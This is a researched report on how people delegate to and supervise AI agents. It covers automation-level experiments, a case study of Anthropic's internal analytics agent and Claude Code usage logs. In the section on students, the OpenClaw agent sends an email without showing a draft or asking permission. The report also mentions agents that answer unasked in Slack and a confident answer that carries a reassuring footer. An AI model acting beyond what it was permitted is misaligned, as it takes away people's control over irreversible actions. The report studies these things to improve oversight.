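An analyst can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the shop's agent is wrong 5% of the time, and its analysts can choose between the three reviews from the earlier example: a $5 glance, a $40 reading of the query and a $200 recomputation. One analyst reads the query for every question. Another adjusts the review to the stakes, but too little, and glances at every answer except the most important one. The table shows how much worse each does, on average, than with the best review.

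| Cost of a wrong answer | Best review | Loss from always reading the query | Loss from adjusting too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | $37.00 | $3.75 |
| $1,000 | A glance | $17.50 | $0 |
| $5,000 | Reading the query | $0 | $52.50 |
| $20,000 | Recomputing the figure | $140.00 | $140.00 |
| Total | | $194.50 | $196.25 |

The colleague responds to the stakes, yet the two lose almost the same amount.

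When people choose badly, the remedy depends on the reason. An analyst may misjudge the AI, for example by assuming it is always right because they have never seen it fail. They may overrate their own ability to spot errors such as a double-counted customer. Or they may know that another setting would be better but not bother to change it.

### Most people find a level and stay there

Automation is adaptable when the user chooses its level, and adaptive when the system changes the level itself. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex workplace, with up to six levels of automation to choose from. About 95% of them used one level more than half the time. Participants strongly preferred the middle of the range to either end. Most of them seldom switched levels, and when they did, they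 usually moved only a little.

Staying at one level makes sense if it is the right level and the reliability and stakes don't change during a session, so experiments that vary the reliability are more informative. In one of them, 40 people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process, with automation that was either 100% or 50% reliable. They then worked for two and a half hours with a system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Most still did not switch often. They settled on a level that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them. In another simulation, with 45 participants and reliabilities of 50%, 70% and 99%, people tended to prefer lower levels of automation when reliability was low. That is the right direction, but the result doesn't show whether they moved far enough.

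If people behave the same way with analytics agents, many will stay close to the default setting, so the choice of default will matter a great deal.

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, compared students who could choose their level of automation with students who could not. The students had to tell very brief flashes of a line on a screen from slightly longer ones, and do the same with tones. They had help from software that was right 90% of the time. In one experiment, 36 students could switch between four levels, ranging from working alone to having the software answer, with three seconds to veto it. In a separate experiment, 32 other students each had a fixed level. Half answered first and then saw the software's answer, and half had the software answer first and could veto it.

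Thropp and colleagues scored the students on a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing. By the standard formula, software that correctly identifies 90% of long signals and 90% of short ones scores about 2.56.

| | Lines | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose their level | 1.14 | 2.16 |
| Students with a fixed level | 1.37 | 2.84 |
| The software alone | 2.56 | 2.56 |

The students with a fixed level did better, but the comparison is weak. Thropp and colleagues did not randomly assign students between the two experiments, and the averages for students who chose their level include answers they gave before seeing the software's answers.

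The results for the lines are clearer. Students with a choice could have scored about 2.56 by selecting the highest level and never using the veto. Even after taking the software's advice, they averaged only 1.25 when handling lines and tones at once. They responded to difficulty by using the highest level more for lines than for tones, and more with two tasks (41% of the time) than with one (30%), but they still used it far too little. Because the software's reliability never changed, the experiment can't show whether they would have responded to changes in reliability.

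Thropp and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: attending to the options took extra work, students did not see that they needed help, or they preferred a less effective way of working. The experiments cannot distinguish between these reasons. However, students said they generally trusted their own decisions, so misjudging themselves was probably part of the reason.

### Setting an alarm

The control most like a physical slider in this research is an adjustable alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also causes more false alarms. The classifiers that stop actions in Genie Code and CoCo involve the same trade-off, but users can't adjust them.

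Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, had 72 engineering students act as quality inspectors. Software showed a red or green signal for each product, and the student decided whether to make or discard it. The signal was their only information about that product. Students set the software's threshold by clicking on a horizontal bar and could move it after every ten products. At the start of each batch, they learned what share of the products was faulty, 15% or 85%, and how many points they would lose for each kind of mistake. They lost either 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, or the other way round.

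The best threshold follows from these numbers. The software should show red when its measurement is at least β times as typical of a faulty product as of an intact one, where

*β = (share intact ÷ share faulty) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed fault)*

When 15% of products are faulty and misses are the more expensive mistake, β is 85/15 × 50/120, or about 2.4. When false alarms are more expensive, β rises to 13.6, so the software needs much stronger evidence before it shows red.

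The students moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the costs changed. On the bar's logarithmic scale, which ran from −4 to 4, they should have moved it by about 3.5 when the fault rate changed, but they moved it by about 1.9 on average. When the costs changed, they should have moved it by about 1.7, but they moved it by less than 0.5.

The usual explanations account for little of this. The students inspected nothing themselves, so they could not have overrated their inspection skills. Moving the threshold took only two clicks, so it required little effort. Working out how the software would behave at each setting was difficult without help, but the costs were on the screen the whole time, so missing information does not explain the students' weak response to them.

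When Botzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 57 other students, they asked how people had picked a threshold. Many had aimed to be about 95% sure of one kind of outcome and about 85% sure of the other. Someone who aims for a comfortable percentage will pick much the same setting whether a mistake loses them 50 points or 120. An analytics user could likewise decide that an agent that is right 95% of the time is good enough for both a casual question and a statement to investors.

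A wrong setting doesn't always hurt performance much. Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who adjusted their own warning thresholds did almost as well as people whose software always used the best threshold, even though about 30% of their adjustments went in the wrong direction.

They also describe an experiment with a forecasting system, which is closer to business analysis. Users were more satisfied when they could change the display and choose the forecasting model, but their forecasts did not improve overall because some chose inferior models. Those who chose accurate models did better than people who were assigned the same models.

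People may not recognise the better setting even after trying it. In an experiment with a simulated spell-checker, 47 people edited texts at different alert thresholds. The best threshold depended on the user's ability and the difficulty of the text. For skilled users working on easier passages, a more sensitive threshold reduced errors by 30%. But participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold at which they had made fewer errors.

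Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed why users find it hard to choose a good alerting threshold. Users react strongly to false alarms and struggle to collect the information they need to choose well. Approval prompts raise both problems. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions would do harm, and an analyst sees twenty prompts a day. On average, the analyst will see one harmful action every fifty working days, and the other 999 prompts will only interrupt them. After a month, the analyst may well have seen no evidence that the prompts do any good. Meyer and Sheridan conclude that users often cannot identify the best setting, and that designers should work out what users would need to know before giving them control.

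### Which cases to hand over

Users of Golden Analytics decide how much to delegate each time they make a request. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) studied a simple version of that decision. They asked 449 online workers to identify what was in 100 photographs, with ten possible answers for each. Some had to answer every question themselves, and others could pass any photograph to an image-recognition AI. The researchers told this second group how accurate the AI was and paid them five cents for each correct answer, whether the worker or the AI gave it.

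| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI could pass photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the work | 89.9% |

Participants could have scored 77% by passing everything to the AI. Those who chose what to pass on scored lower on average, and did not do reliably better than people who had no AI.

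The AI divided the work much better by handing a photograph to a person whenever it estimated its own chance of being right at below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This rule worked because the AI's estimates were good. They averaged 76.9% over the 100 photographs, and the AI was right about 77 of them. Fügener and colleagues calculated the rule's result afterwards by combining the AI's answers with answers that people had already given.

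In a further experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were of each answer on a scale from 1 to 4. Of the photographs they kept for themselves, they got 43% right when least certain and 87% right when most certain. But among the harder photographs, which fewer than 70% of people could identify, neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty. People delegated the photographs they thought were difficult, but they were poor at recognising which ones actually were.

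Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they themselves know. The two other explanations fit less well because participants knew how accurate the AI was overall, and passing a photograph to the AI took one click and saved them the work of comparing ten answers.

Besides misjudging themselves, people often failed to act on the doubts they had. When they rated their certainty at 3 out of 4, they were right only 68% of the time, which is below the AI's average. In one group, software automatically passed every photograph rated below full certainty to the AI, which amounted to about a third of the photographs. People who decided for themselves passed on only 13%.

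Participants delegated less when the AI was less accurate. When Fügener and colleagues later blurred the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%, participants delegated 7.6% of them to the AI. A month later, in an experiment with the original photographs, that experiment's participants delegated 12%. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the AI's accuracy may not explain the difference.

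In the later experiment, participants got only 53% right, even with the AI's help, when passing every photograph to the AI would have given them 77%. Half of them passed on no more than one photograph in a hundred. Fügener and colleagues link the low score to a general drop in the quality of online workers during the pandemic. Some participants had probably stopped trying, since the lowest score was 7% and guessing gives 10%.

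The trouble with hard cases may well also arise when people define an active customer, though that task is very different from identifying a dog in a photograph. An analyst who doesn't know that the orders table contains test orders has no reason to feel less certain than one who has removed them.

### Consultants and a business problem

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, gave 244 consultants a task much closer to business analysis. They all used GPT-4 to work out which of a company's brands to recommend and to write a memo to its chief executive, and nobody told them how to divide the work. Candelon and colleagues sorted the consultants into three groups by what they did in almost 5,000 exchanges with the AI.

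| Group | Share | How they divided the work | Accuracy of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Decided what to do and how, and used the AI for particular jobs | Highest |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Decided what to do, but worked with the AI on every part of it | Lower |
| Self-automators | 27% | Left the whole task to the AI | Lower |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth between 2013 and 2017, and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one prompt and finished in one or two exchanges. Of this group, 44% handed in the AI's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

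The experiment had one task, so it can't show whether consultants would have worked differently if the AI had been better or the stakes higher. In this task, 86% of them did not work in the way associated with the most accurate recommendations. The centaurs, the roughly 34 people who did, chose to work that way. They may have been better analysts to begin with, and could have given the right answer however they used the AI. A researcher would have to assign people to the centaurs' method at random to find out whether it causes better results.

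GPT-4 is also an old model, from 2023. A current agent might do the whole analysis correctly, and leaving the task to it would then look like a good choice rather than a lazy one, but the consultants in the experiment had no such agent.

The groups seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. Cyborgs often misjudged the AI. They questioned its answers and asked it to check its own work, but its confident arguments for a wrong answer sometimes convinced them. Tools that let users check an answer by asking the same agent whether it is sure could mislead users in the same way. The obvious explanation for self-automators is that they wanted to save effort, even though they knew someone would assess their performance. They may also have trusted GPT-4 too much, and how they worked is consistent with either explanation. Candelon and colleagues do not report how well any of the consultants judged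 their own ability.

Cyborgs and centaurs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business and cyborgs learned how to work with AI, while self-automators did neither.

Candelon and colleagues also point out that a record of acceptances may not distinguish a consultant who accepts the AI's first answer from one who accepts its tenth after a long argument. Any study of how often users approve an agent's work will have the same problem.

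### What students wanted to approve

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used chatbots but had little or no experience of handing work to an agent. After each task, they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
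|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | Moderate | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

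All 20 students objected to OpenClaw sending the email without showing a draft, although most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. One student admitted asking for the email to be sent but still thought the agent should have paused first.

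Neither stakes nor privacy alone can explain this. Students were least keen on being asked first when the agent picked out the final version of an assignment, which had the highest stakes and the same privacy rating as the email. Pochampally and colleagues think the email was different because nobody could take it back and another person would read it. They also classed the assignment task as irreversible, but the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

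The last two columns have the most useful numbers for analytics. The students' wish to approve an action varied sharply between tasks, while their wish to check a result varied only slightly, and those small differences could be due to chance. In written comments on the assignment task, students often said they would double-check the file themselves. Still, people like these would probably want an approval prompt before the shop emails its discount vouchers, but might not check a customer count more carefully because it was going to investors.

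The students never set a level, so this is evidence of responsiveness in what people say they want, not in what they choose. They also all did the tasks in the same order and rated how successful the agent seemed, not whether it was right, so the test of closeness can't be applied. They misjudged what the agent would do without asking more than they misjudged its competence. Eight of the 20 were surprised that it had saved a schedule as a file.

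Regret can reveal that an agent had too much freedom to act, but not that it made a silent error.

A limited search found no experiment that measured how well people choose an autonomy slider setting or approval mode in an analytics product. Such an experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give analysts an agent with a known error rate, set a different penalty for a mistake on each question, and compare the autonomy level the analysts chose with the level that would have minimized losses. Until somebody does this, any claim that users of these products choose well or badly rests on studies involving inspectors, photographs and consultants.

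### Aids that researchers have tested

If people choose poorly, a product might help them do better. Researchers have tried several ways.

| Aid | Result with the aid | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing how often each signal would be right (Botzer and colleagues) | 8.67 points lost per product | 11.75 |
| Showing what share of faults the software would catch, and how often it would raise a false alarm (Botzer and colleagues) | 9.87 points lost per product | 11.75 |
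| Explaining when to delegate (Fügener and colleagues) | 76.7% correct | 74.8% |
| Delegating automatically when people were unsure (Fügener and colleagues) | 77.5% correct | 74.8% |
| Giving the right answer after every photograph (Fügener and colleagues) | 54.4% correct | 53.4% |

The results in the first and fourth rows are statistically reliable. The others could be due to chance, although the display in the second row helped reliably when Botzer and colleagues repeated their experiment.

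**Information about reliability.** In the first row, students could see how likely a product was to be faulty after a red signal and intact after a green one, for any threshold. With this display, they adjusted almost perfectly to the fault rate. Students who instead saw the share of faults that the software would catch made only about a third of the necessary adjustment. Both displays described the same software, but only the first showed how likely a product is to be faulty when the light turns red, which is what an inspector needs to know at that point.

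The equivalent in an analytics tool would be a note beside an answer, such as "analysts found an error in 4% of reviewed answers of this kind". That figure would leave out any errors the analysts missed.

Information of this kind did not help the students adjust to the stakes. Those with the most useful display made only about a tenth of the adjustment that the change in costs called for. A product that reports how reliable its agent is may therefore still need to ask users what the answer is for. MIT Sloan suggests interfaces that show how uncertain an AI's response is or ask people questions before they start, but the experiment with the consultants tested neither.

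Fügener and colleagues advised one group to pass to the AI every photograph they were not fully certain about. The share they passed on rose from 13% to 34%, so people were quite willing to follow a rule. Their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, probably because the rule relied on their certainty, which was a poor guide on hard photographs. When the software applied the rule automatically, people reported somewhat more certainty than the difficulty of the photographs justified. Fügener and colleagues suspect that some did so to keep the decision for themselves. Users of an analytics product could also overstate their certainty if the product used it to decide how much to check.

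**Feedback.** After every photograph, one group saw their own answer, the AI's and the correct one. They passed 12.4% of photographs to the AI, barely more than the 12.0% passed on without feedback. Analysts get far less feedback than this, so the result gives little reason to hope that experience alone will teach users to delegate well. However, the participants were the careless ones from 2021, and better motivated people might learn more.

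Some products let users decide how much the AI explains. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it showed more of its reasoning, but that letting them choose how much they saw was no better than a fixed setting.

The largest gain in any of these experiments came when the AI, rather than people, chose which photographs to hand over. That AI reached 87%, and even with the blurred photographs it gained about nine percentage points over working alone. An analytics agent could likewise ask for a review only when it is unsure, but it would need a good estimate of its own chance of error, as the image-recognition AI had. An agent that counts shipped orders because it assumes that is the company's rule may estimate a low chance of error and so not ask for a review.

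## A deployed system: Anthropic's report on its own analytics agent

Anthropic's data team has published two accounts of the analytics agent that the company's employees use. The first, from 3 June 2026, explains how the team made the agent accurate. In the second, from 13 August, Peng and Zhao explain how the team brought it into Slack, a workplace chat program. According to Anthropic, the agent handles 95% of business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy. If both figures hold in everyday use, the agent answers 950 of every 1,000 questions and gets about 48 of those answers wrong.

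The employees who ask the questions control little of the checking. The data team decides which sources the agent uses, when a second AI challenges its work and which answers need a person's approval. This case is useful because specialists make the choices for users, and many people in the experiments on delegation chose badly when the choice was theirs.

### From question to answer

Suppose the imaginary shop had this agent and the director asked it for last quarter's active customers. The agent would begin by reading a skill, a folder of written instructions. Anthropic has published a template of its main skill with the internal details removed. An agent that followed it would take these steps:

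1. Check whether the question involves restricted data, or has high enough stakes to need extra validation.
2. Clarify the period, the group of customers and the business decision that the number will inform.
3. Look for a dashboard that already covers the question.
4. Search the semantic layer for a definition of "active customer", have the layer turn it into SQL, and run the query.
5. Write its own SQL only if the semantic layer doesn't cover the question.
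6. Have a second AI agent review the query, and fix any serious fault before answering.
7. Report the number, the filters behind it and a footer about its source.

The agent can ask what decision the number will be used for, and so learn how serious a mistake would be. The students who set alarm thresholds hardly took that into account.

The template requires the agent to use the semantic layer and rules out common reasons for skipping it, such as needing to join two tables. According to the template, the most common kind of wrong answer occurs when the agent writes its own filter for a group that the semantic layer already defines. At the shop, for example, the agent might write its own filter to remove test orders by staff.

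### Three causes of error

Anthropic attributes the overwhelming majority of wrong answers to ambiguous terms, outdated information and failure to find the right source.

Terms are ambiguous because hundreds of fields in a large database could match a word such as "active". The team mainly deals with this by giving the agent fewer fields to choose from. The team keeps a small set of approved tables, each with a clear owner, and removes near-duplicates. The agent takes its definitions from the semantic layer. The team also tried having an AI model write those definitions from raw tables and past queries. They looked plausible but contained the same ambiguities, and the agent did worse on tests with them than with a smaller set that people had curated. Claude may now draft the documentation, but a person has to own each definition.

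Some outside evidence supports relying on a semantic layer. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) had two AI models answer 11 questions about insurance data, 20 times each. The models were right 84% and 90% of the time when they wrote their own SQL, and 100% and 98% when they chose from defined metrics and software wrote the SQL. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, and they had to extend theirs before it could answer three of the 11 questions. They point out that a question the layer doesn't cover produces an error message, whereas a model that writes its own SQL may return a plausible wrong number. But a semantic layer can't stop an agent from picking the wrong metric, such as customers who ordered last quarter instead of active customers.

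The agent's instructions go out of date as the data behind them changes. Within about a month of launch, its accuracy on test questions fell from about 95% to about 65%, because the team was not yet maintaining the skills systematically. Wrong answers rose from about one in 20 to more than one in three. Under the earlier inequality, a $40 review that catches 60% of errors was worthwhile at launch if an error would cost more than about $1,333. A month later, it was worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $190. An employee who had judged the agent correctly at launch and not revised that judgment would have trusted it far too much by then, although no setting had changed and the answers probably looked the same.

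The team now keeps the skills alongside the code that defines the tables. An automated check flags any change to a reporting table that leaves the skills untouched. About 90% of changes to the data models now include a change to a skill. The Slack version rereads the skills for every conversation.

*Two Paths to Agentic Analytics*, a newsletter article comparing this agent with OpenAI's, calls the drop to 65% the real lesson of Anthropic's account. OpenAI automatically refreshes its agent's table descriptions every day, but the article notes that the company has published no figures showing that this keeps the agent accurate. Xu and colleagues do warn that without a tight feedback loop, declines in quality are "inevitable and invisible".

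Instructions can also conflict. *Institutional knowledge doesn't scale* describes a data agent at incident.io, a company that makes software for handling technical incidents. An automated audit of the agent's instructions found two files that were both meant for questions about annual recurring revenue over 12 months, so the agent could have used either one at random.

The agent may also fail to find the right information even when it exists and is current. Anthropic's skill therefore points it to about 30 reference files, which explain what a row in each table represents, what the table leaves out, and which mistakes a senior analyst would warn about.

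The team also tested an alternative, giving the agent thousands of files of analysts' old SQL to search and confirming that it read them before every answer. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The files contained the answer to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, but the agent was no more likely to get those questions right than the others. An agent at the shop could have the same trouble if it found four old queries for active customers, each with a different rule, and nothing to show which rule the company uses now.

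### What the accuracy figures measure

Anthropic tests the agent on questions with known answers. Claude writes some from popular dashboards, and people check these. It writes others from company documents to cover less common topics. Without the skills, the agent answered at most 21% of the questions correctly. With them, it consistently scores above 95% overall and often around 99% in certain subjects.

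This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the written instructions alone, because the skills also send the agent to the semantic layer. At another company, the same instructions would be of little use without the approved tables and definitions they refer to.

Anthropic doesn't say how it measured the headline accuracy of about 95%, but its other accuracy figures come from test questions. It warns that such tests don't show how an agent performs in live use. Real questions may be vaguer than the test questions Claude writes, or concern a product that nobody has documented yet. Anthropic advises other companies to aim for nearly 100% on their tests, because a high score shows only that there are no obvious gaps.

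The test questions are not independent of the instructions either. When a user corrects the agent, the team fixes the relevant reference file and may also add the question to the tests. This is sensible maintenance, but it means the score partly measures whether known mistakes have stayed fixed. New questions written by people who had not seen the instructions would be a harder test.

*Case Study 1.3*, a teaching page for a course on big data, adds that all these scores come from one company's own data and questions. It contrasts them with the 16% to 77% range it gives for scores on BIRD, a public benchmark that covers many unfamiliar databases. Anthropic hasn't reported a BIRD score for this agent, so the 95% score is not evidence that the agent would beat other systems.

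The other headline figure is the share of queries that the agent handles, which is easily mistaken for the share of analysts' work that it has replaced. Ramp (2025), a financial technology company, reports that its own agent answered 1,476 questions in four weeks, compared with 66 in the channel where people answer questions, which gives the agent a 96% share. But Ramp also says that employees now ask 10 to 20 times as many questions as before, mostly ones they would previously have kept to themselves. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its automated queries an analyst would otherwise have answered.

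### A second AI challenges the answer

Before the agent replies, it passes its work to another instance of Claude with instructions to challenge every assumption behind the answer. This raised accuracy on the test questions by 6%. It also used 32% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and answers took 72% longer.

Anthropic doesn't give the scores before and after the review. If the review raised accuracy from 89% to 95%, it removed six of every 11 errors, or about 55%. That is close to the 54% of wrong answers that people caught in the third Magentic-UI study, although the tasks were quite different.

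The review is also cheap. If an answer costs 50 cents in tokens and takes one minute, the review adds 16 cents and 43 seconds, or about $1.12 in total if the director's time is worth $80 an hour. Six in every 100 reviews turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the review is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $19. A $40 review by an analyst that prevented just as many errors would be worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $667. It therefore makes sense for the template to require an AI review of every query, but not for an analyst to read them all.

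The team tried to speed up the review by using a cheaper model, but this lost most of the gain in accuracy and saved hardly any time. A company that sets up a similar review with a weaker model may therefore pay for a check that improves accuracy very little.

Even a strong AI reviewer can miss an outdated definition that it shares with the agent. An analyst who checks the answer afterwards is likely to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because the AI review has probably removed the easier ones.

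OpenAI relies more on its agent's assessment of its own work than Anthropic does, whose template forbids the agent from approving its own query. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that overconfidence is "a really big problem", because the agent tends to settle on a table and start the analysis too soon. The team now tells the agent to compare more tables first. They also ask it at the end how well the task went. Tang considers the agent fairly good at judging this, but gave no figures.

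### Where people still check

Anthropic's data team has moved most human review from the agent's answers to the definitions and skills behind them, where one correction helps every reader. Ramp made a similar change. It had tried something close to reviewing every answer by alerting a specialist to each question in their field, but the work grew with the number of questions and recreated the bottleneck its agent was supposed to remove. Ramp now tests the agent's instructions instead, including whether the agent uses the expected tables and steps.

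The agent also has to pass a test in each business area at Anthropic before that area's staff can announce it to colleagues. Initially, it had to answer about 90% of the area's test questions correctly. Anthropic finds little benefit in having more than a few dozen questions per topic, but a set of that size gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the agent gets 36 of 40 right, its true accuracy on questions of that kind could be from about 77% to 96%. The agent could also pass while getting an area's most important figure wrong every time, so the team compares its answers for each area's main figures with an approved dashboard every day.

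A person must sign off on anything that goes to the company's leadership. This ties the amount of checking to the stakes, in line with the inequality, but the audience doesn't always reflect how much an error would cost. The shop's voucher mailing could waste $20,000 without any executive seeing the list. The rule also works only if somebody remembers to apply it when a figure from a casual Slack exchange ends up in a leadership presentation.

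Grab, a Southeast Asian delivery and transport company, describes different triggers for human review in its more autonomous analytics work: unusual results, new kinds of question and sensitive breakdowns of the data. These rules would probably catch some important errors that never reach an executive, but a wrong number that looks normal could still get through.

For everything else, the reader has to judge whether an answer needs checking. The provenance footer helps by showing whether the number came from the semantic layer, an approved reference or a raw table, how recent the data is and which team owns it. The template also includes a confidence level and a note that the AI review took place. Anthropic says the footer doesn't make an answer more correct, but a reader who sees "raw table, freshness unknown" should verify the number before passing it on.

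*Two Paths to Agentic Analytics* objects that this assumes the reader is an analyst or data scientist who can interpret such details. The sales director may not know why a raw table is riskier than the semantic layer. A simple instruction such as "ask the finance data team before using this figure" would be more useful to them.

A wrong answer can also come with a reassuring footer. If the agent picked the metric for customers with an order in the quarter from the shop's semantic layer, it would report 200,000 active customers instead of 300,000. The footer would still show the most trusted kind of source, fresh data and a completed review. Like the green ticks in the Magentic-UI experiment, the note about the AI review could make people more confident in a wrong answer. Anthropic has published no figures on whether employees check more when the footer signals a problem.

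The team admits that none of these measures fully catches silent errors, and that it doesn't have a robust solution yet.

### The agent in Slack

The agent answered more than 75% of the questions posted in one of Anthropic's data channels over a month, typically within a minute or two. It answered "even without being called", so some employees who wrote to their colleagues got a reply from an AI they had not asked. The data team had effectively chosen the autonomy level for the whole channel.

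The agent also makes some of that choice itself. In one channel, an automated routine decides whether to answer each new question, investigate further or bring in a person. A similar arrangement worked well in the photograph experiment, where the AI estimated its own accuracy correctly. Peng and Zhao don't report how often Anthropic's agent answers questions it should have passed to a person.

Readers in Slack lack context, so the team puts data quality warnings in the footer, next to the number. It also keeps conversations in shared channels, where anyone who knows the subject can join in. If the director's question appeared in such a channel, a colleague from finance might see the answer and point out that it uses the wrong definition.

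Open channels risk disclosing data, because everyone in a channel has the same access through the agent, whatever their own permissions. Anthropic therefore lets the agent read only approved tables, hides columns that contain personal information and allows only the data team to add it to a channel. By contrast, OpenAI's agent uses each employee's own permissions and, according to VentureBeat, never appears in public channels. That protects the data better, but fewer colleagues can notice the agent's mistakes.

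To monitor accuracy between tests, the team counts thumbs-down reactions and corrections. Every few hours, an agent also searches the channels for phrases such as "that's the wrong table" and drafts a fix for the responsible specialist to approve. These methods can find only errors that somebody notices. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and readers object to ten of them. If readers become more trusting and object to only five, the complaint rate halves even though the agent is no more accurate.

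The team also tracks how many queries use the governed data layer, a measure that doesn't depend on complaints. A drop almost always means that a skill is out of date or that people have begun to ask a new kind of question. Peng and Zhao call this the most actionable number they track. The team can tell from a drop that errors have become more likely, but not which answers are wrong.

The agent's job also seems to have grown between the two accounts. Under the June template, it should refer claims about root causes to the team responsible. In August, Peng and Zhao give the example of an answer that links a 12% drop in sign-ups to a payment failure the same morning. Such explanations are useful, but they are harder to test than a count because there may be no agreed answer to compare them with. The June accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often these explanations are right.

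### What outside readers made of it

Both accounts promote products that Anthropic sells, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures, so there is reason for caution about the favourable ones. The unfavourable figures deserve more weight because a company has little to gain from reporting that its model scored at most 21% without help or lost 30 points in a month.

Data Analysis Journal, a weekly newsletter, praised this openness but argued that few companies could repeat the result. It counted at least 30 full-time data scientists and analysts at Anthropic, about 2% of the staff at the time, and noted that most companies have no semantic layer. Anthropic says a handful of approved tables, a few dozen test questions and a short skill provide most of the benefit, but it gives no accuracy figure for this basic version.

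The newsletter's author also doubts that retrieving numbers is the hard part. In the author's experience, managers ask questions such as how much retention would fall if the company dropped two features, and analysts often have to tell them that the data can't answer these. The author once spent more than four months building a tool that let business teams fetch their own data. The teams then needed more of the analysts' time, because they couldn't tell whether the data answered their questions.

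Other companies report the reverse. GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* says questions in its analytics channels have fallen dramatically, and people now ask analysts only the complicated ones. At Grab, mechanical work such as data preparation and reporting fell from 44% of the tickets analysts closed in February to 30% in June. An agent that can explain its answers may need less support than the newsletter author's tool, but neither company reports how often employees misunderstand the answers.

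Some critics object to letting a language model write queries at all. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reports Claude Now Handles 95% of Internal Analytics Queries* mentions practitioners who think analytics should always return the same result for the same request. *A vision of AI for data work*, an essay that predates the June account, makes a similar case. It describes a product manager who had Claude write a query of several hundred lines to analyse an experiment. The result looked plausible, but its author, a data scientist, skimmed the query and thought it was probably wrong. The essay recommends that AI translate questions into simple requests to trusted tools, whose results are much easier to check.

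Anthropic's agent largely follows that advice when the semantic layer covers a question. The objection applies more to questions the layer doesn't cover, where the agent writes its own SQL. Anthropic reports 95% accuracy overall but doesn't separate the two cases. Separate figures would be more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust an answer.

### Figures from other companies

Few companies publish accuracy figures for their internal agents, and most of the figures they do publish measure speed or use. One exception is Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company whose agent also works in Slack. According to ZenML's *Evolution of Hermes V3*, improvements to the agent raised the accuracy of its queries from 54% to 93%.

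| Company | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Swiggy, according to ZenML | 54%, later 93% | Accuracy of queries |
| Grab | 53%, later 67% | Metric questions answered with no human involved |
| Grab | 63%, later 90% | Requests for data answered with no human involved |
| Grab | 50%, later 81% | Requests for SQL answered with no human involved |
| GitHub | Three times faster | Time to reach the right answer with well-organised background information |
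| OpenAI, according to VentureBeat | Two to four hours | The team's estimate of time saved per query |
| incident.io | More than half | Employees who use the agent every week |

Grab's figures come closest to measuring autonomy, since they show how often the agent finished without help. But a question also counts as answered without human involvement if the agent gives a wrong number and the person who asked accepts it. The share of questions counted this way could therefore rise either because the agent improved or because people stopped questioning its answers.

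## Usage logs, fieldwork and surveys: how people supervise agents at work

Companies that sell AI agents can see what their users approve, refuse and interrupt. Their logs cover far more people than any experiment, and they record real work. But most published logs come from programmers, and logs show what users clicked but not why.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws mainly on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

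Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic thinks beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but other explanations would produce the same figures. An agent that never stops for approval gives its user more opportunities to interrupt, so part of the rise may come from the setting. Heavy users may also differ from other users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped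 using it long before then.

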